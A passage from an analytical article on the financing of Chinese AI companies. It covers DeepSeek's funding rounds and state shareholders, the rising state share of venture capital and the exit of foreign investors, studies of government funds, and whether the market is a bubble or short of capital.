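| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
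| The battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| State-linked investors | about 1 | about 28.5 |
| Everyone else | about 12 | about 49.5 |
| **Total** | **51** | **105.5** |

The state's share of funding rose from 2% to 27%. The only sizeable state investor in DeepSeek's June round was the national AI fund, which put in about 1 billion yuan. Press reports in May had named the national chip fund as the lead investor, and Fortune wrote that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government.

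New investors received about 17.4% of DeepSeek in the second round, judging by the rise in its registered capital. That would have reduced Liang's stake from 81.6% to about 67%. State-linked investors now own roughly 5% of the company, up from 0.28%.

The partnership that holds the second-round investors' shares owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, but the company issued 17.4%. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would buy at the round's valuation. The national AI fund reportedly invested that amount again, so it probably bought its shares directly, as it did in June.

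Some of the state-linked money in the second round came from outside industrial policy. China Mobile and an entity under the state-backed brokerage CITIC Securities each contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, according to Yicai Global, and together they supplied more than half of the state total. 郑 reports that CITIC Securities is also preparing DeepSeek's IPO, so it has a commercial reason to be a shareholder. Still, Rhodium Group's expectation that state-led investment would stay focused on chips looks a little too strong after this round.

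The June investors' five-year ban on selling may also be less strict than it first appeared. Zhidongxi later reported that the ban ends early if DeepSeek lists. If so, an IPO in 2027 could let these investors sell years before 2031.

### The state's share of private capital

"State-linked" usually covers government bodies, guidance funds, state-owned companies and banks, and the investment firms they control. Sources differ in which investors they count as state-linked and in what they measure.

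| Measure | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| State share of money committed to private equity funds (Zerone) | just under 79% in 2021 | over 90% in 2025 |
| State share of new contributions to venture funds | – | 82% in 2024 |
| Share of fund capital that state-backed managers run (Zero2IPO) | about 70% at the end of 2025 | 71% in the first half of 2026 |
| AI deals with a government-linked investor (PitchBook) | fewer than 10 a year before 2018 | over 140 in 2025 |

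The first row comes from *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), the second from Wang, the third from Kwan and Caixin, and the last from Tng and George. *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) attributes more than 80% of the market's money to government funds alone. Wang gives almost the same figure for all state capital at about the same time, so Yue is probably using the narrower term, "government funds", loosely.

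A privately run fund can be almost entirely state-financed. Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025) quotes a manager in Sichuan who said that 90% of his firm's investors now represented state capital, though most had once been private. A database that classifies investors by who runs them would still record any shares his firm bought in a robot maker as a private investment.

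Partly for that reason, PitchBook's count of 140 looks very small next to these percentages. It is about 14% of the 1,013 AI deals in 2025, and the true share could be lower because the chart seems to count a deal again for each investor of a given type. It shows 1,205 deals for venture firms, more than the total number that took place.

Caixin's September analysis describes a growing state role in the market. In the first half of 2026, 18 funds left the industry association's register for every new one that joined. Local regulators now vet managers before they can register and want to know who will invest, while investors want to know that the manager will be approved. Managers backed by a state company can get past this more easily because they already have their money. Just over a third of managers had state backing, but they ran 71% of the capital.

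The analysis also calls the market a "dumbbell". State funds are told to invest early and in small companies, so they crowd into the first rounds, while AI leaders raise billions at the other end. Companies in between, which have a product but need money to expand, struggle to raise it unless they are in a fashionable field. The crowding at the early end must be mostly in the number of deals, since the smallest rounds account for very little of the money.

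### How foreign money left

Foreign investors provided 91% of the money that Chinese venture and private equity funds raised in 2006, but only 2% in 2025, according to Kwan. American and other foreign firms had built much of the industry and invested early in Alibaba and Tencent.

The Chinese and US governments both contributed to the retreat. China's crackdown on its internet companies in 2021 and its new data laws made the old investments less attractive. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The limits, which took effect in January 2025, ban some investments and require investors to notify the US government of others. Wang reports that many international firms had split off their Chinese businesses, or left, before the rules took effect.

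In late April 2026, China's top economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money in funding rounds without explicit clearance, according to Fortune. The magazine attributes the decision to alarm over Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded AI company Manus. Beijing did not announce the restriction publicly.

The instruction probably had little effect on AI's 48.6% share of equity financing. Moonshot and StepFun both closed rounds of at least $2 billion within about two months of it, so they found enough money elsewhere. Most of the foreign investors had also left years before AI's share jumped.

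Foreign investors still put money into Chinese AI companies. Tng and George put deals with at least one foreign investor at 7.1% of Chinese AI deal value in 2025, and their chart gives 21.6% for the period to 12 April 2026, or about $2 billion in roughly eight deals. With so few deals, a couple of large rounds could explain the whole increase. The measure also counts the full value of a round even if the foreign investor put in only a small part of it.

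### What research on government funds has found

Beraja and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how government venture funds invest in Chinese AI companies. They collected data on 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital and found that 73% of the money went into other funds rather than directly into companies. They traced the money through up to four layers of funds and linked more than 90% of it to companies.

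Government funds had invested in 9,623 AI companies by 2023. The research summary *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, published by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy, gives the impression that 1.4 million AI companies received the money. That figure counts every company whose registration mentions terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", whether or not a fund invested in it.

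The researchers compared the companies by how much software they produced. At the time of investment, those with private backing had produced about three times as much as those with government backing. Output at the government-backed companies then grew by about 500%, faster than at the privately backed ones, but the privately backed companies remained ahead in total output because they had started from a higher base. For example, a company that grows by 500%, from two programs to 12, still produces half as much as one that grows by 300%, from six to 24.

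In 71% of the companies that received both government and private money, the government invested first. SCCEI presents this as a sign that private investors follow the government. The order alone is weak evidence, because government funds may invest earlier in a company's life. Better evidence is that private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when state money had arrived through another fund. This is consistent with investors caring about the government's choice, although the government may have chosen companies that were about to do well anyway.

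Other research suggests that the signal has a downside. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital* draws on 22 interviews with investors, advisers and lawyers, who said that private funds follow government priorities to get later funding and easier IPO approval. The paper also compares industries statistically and finds that government funds led to more new companies in the sectors they support and fewer in the others.

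Fund managers generally dislike taking state money, but many now have little alternative. According to SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid it, and the best-performing private firms dislike it most.

None of this explains the jump in AI's share in 2026. Up to 2023, government funds put 23% of their money into AI companies, and private funds put in 21%. If the state's share of fund money rose from 79% to 90% and those percentages stayed the same, AI's share would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. State money could have caused a large part of the jump only if state funds have come to favor AI much more since 2023, or if private investors now follow them more closely.

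### Bubble, industrial policy or too little money

People who know the market disagree about whether AI companies are getting too much money. Some see a bubble. Wang agrees that the funding looks like one but thinks it is mainly the result of industrial policy. Compared with the United States, China can look short of capital.

The best evidence for a bubble is the gap between valuations and sales. The Information reported that DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan from January to July 2026 and made a net loss. Its second funding round valued it at about 750 times annual revenue at that pace. The multiple is closer to 92 if annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September, but that would require monthly sales of about eight times the January–July average, so either sales rose sharply over the summer or one of the figures is wrong.

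Some insiders are worried. Wu Xiaopeng, an executive at a state-owned investment fund, told Caixin that "emotion is running ahead of evidence". DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partly to hold cash in reserve in case the bubble burst, according to the account Zhidongxi relayed. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had already fallen sharply, partly because their early investors had become free to sell.

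The closure or deregistration of about 80,000 Chinese AI companies in two years is a weaker argument. Using a broad definition, Beraja and colleagues counted about 1.4 million such companies. If the two counts use similar definitions, fewer than 6% closed in two years, which would be unremarkable even in a calm market.

Some investors accept the word "bubble" and defend it. Hu quotes Yuan Bing, the chairman of TCL Capital, who called a bubble a sign of vitality in a young industry and said it could be "healthy". People who own shares in these companies have an obvious reason to think so. Another investor told Hu that funds need to sell some of their shares once a valuation has risen far enough. That is sensible for the fund, but it also fits what a Chinese venture capitalist told Wang, that the market is like a children's game in which players pass a flower around and whoever holds it when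 the drum stops loses.

Wang argues that Beijing can get what it wants even if most investors lose money. Her main precedent is electric cars. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors became very low-cost producers, and BYD outsold Tesla in battery-electric cars in 2025. She sees something similar in AI, where competition among more than 100 near-identical language models cut the price of using them by over 90%. China Leadership Monitor takes a related view and describes a financial system that the Party has rebuilt to tolerate more technological risk.

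This is a good account of why the state might put up with waste, but Wang chose the example of electric cars with hindsight, after they had succeeded. A strategy that works for a product people already know how to make may also not work for research. Kwan argues that state money has helped China catch up in existing technologies but has done little for new ones, and that taxpayers bear the losses. Many data centres from the 2023 boom have run at only 20–30% of capacity.

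Beijing also seems less relaxed about waste than the theory suggests. The 2025 guidelines warn local governments against copying each other and crowding out other investors, and a State Council directive from June 2026 effectively stops counties from launching new funds. Wang thinks these efforts lack force because overcapacity also spreads the technology. The theory fits robotics, where local governments followed Beijing's lead, better than it fits language models, since DeepSeek's founder and private companies paid for nearly all of its June round.

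American AI companies raised between eight and 17 times as much as Chinese ones in the first half of 2026, which is the starting point for the argument that China has too little capital. Tng and George describe capital as more constrained in China than in the United States. High chip prices make the gap worse. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips in China rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. The whole round would buy about 7,000 of these servers at the old price and 5,600 at the new one.

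But those prices are also the best evidence against the argument. If export controls fix the number of chips that reach China, more money for Chinese developers will mostly push up chip prices. The leading companies also have no trouble raising what they ask for. DeepSeek doubled its target and still filled the round. Funds are not short of money overall, either. By Caixin's figures, they raised 1.05 trillion yuan in the first half and invested 565 billion, although the first figure probably includes some money counted twice as it passed from one fund to another.

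The case for a funding shortage is much stronger for companies between the early-stage startups and the well-known leaders. They are too old for state funds that must invest early, and not famous enough to attract Tencent. A valuation bubble among the leaders would not help them, so China could easily have a bubble and a shortage at the same time.
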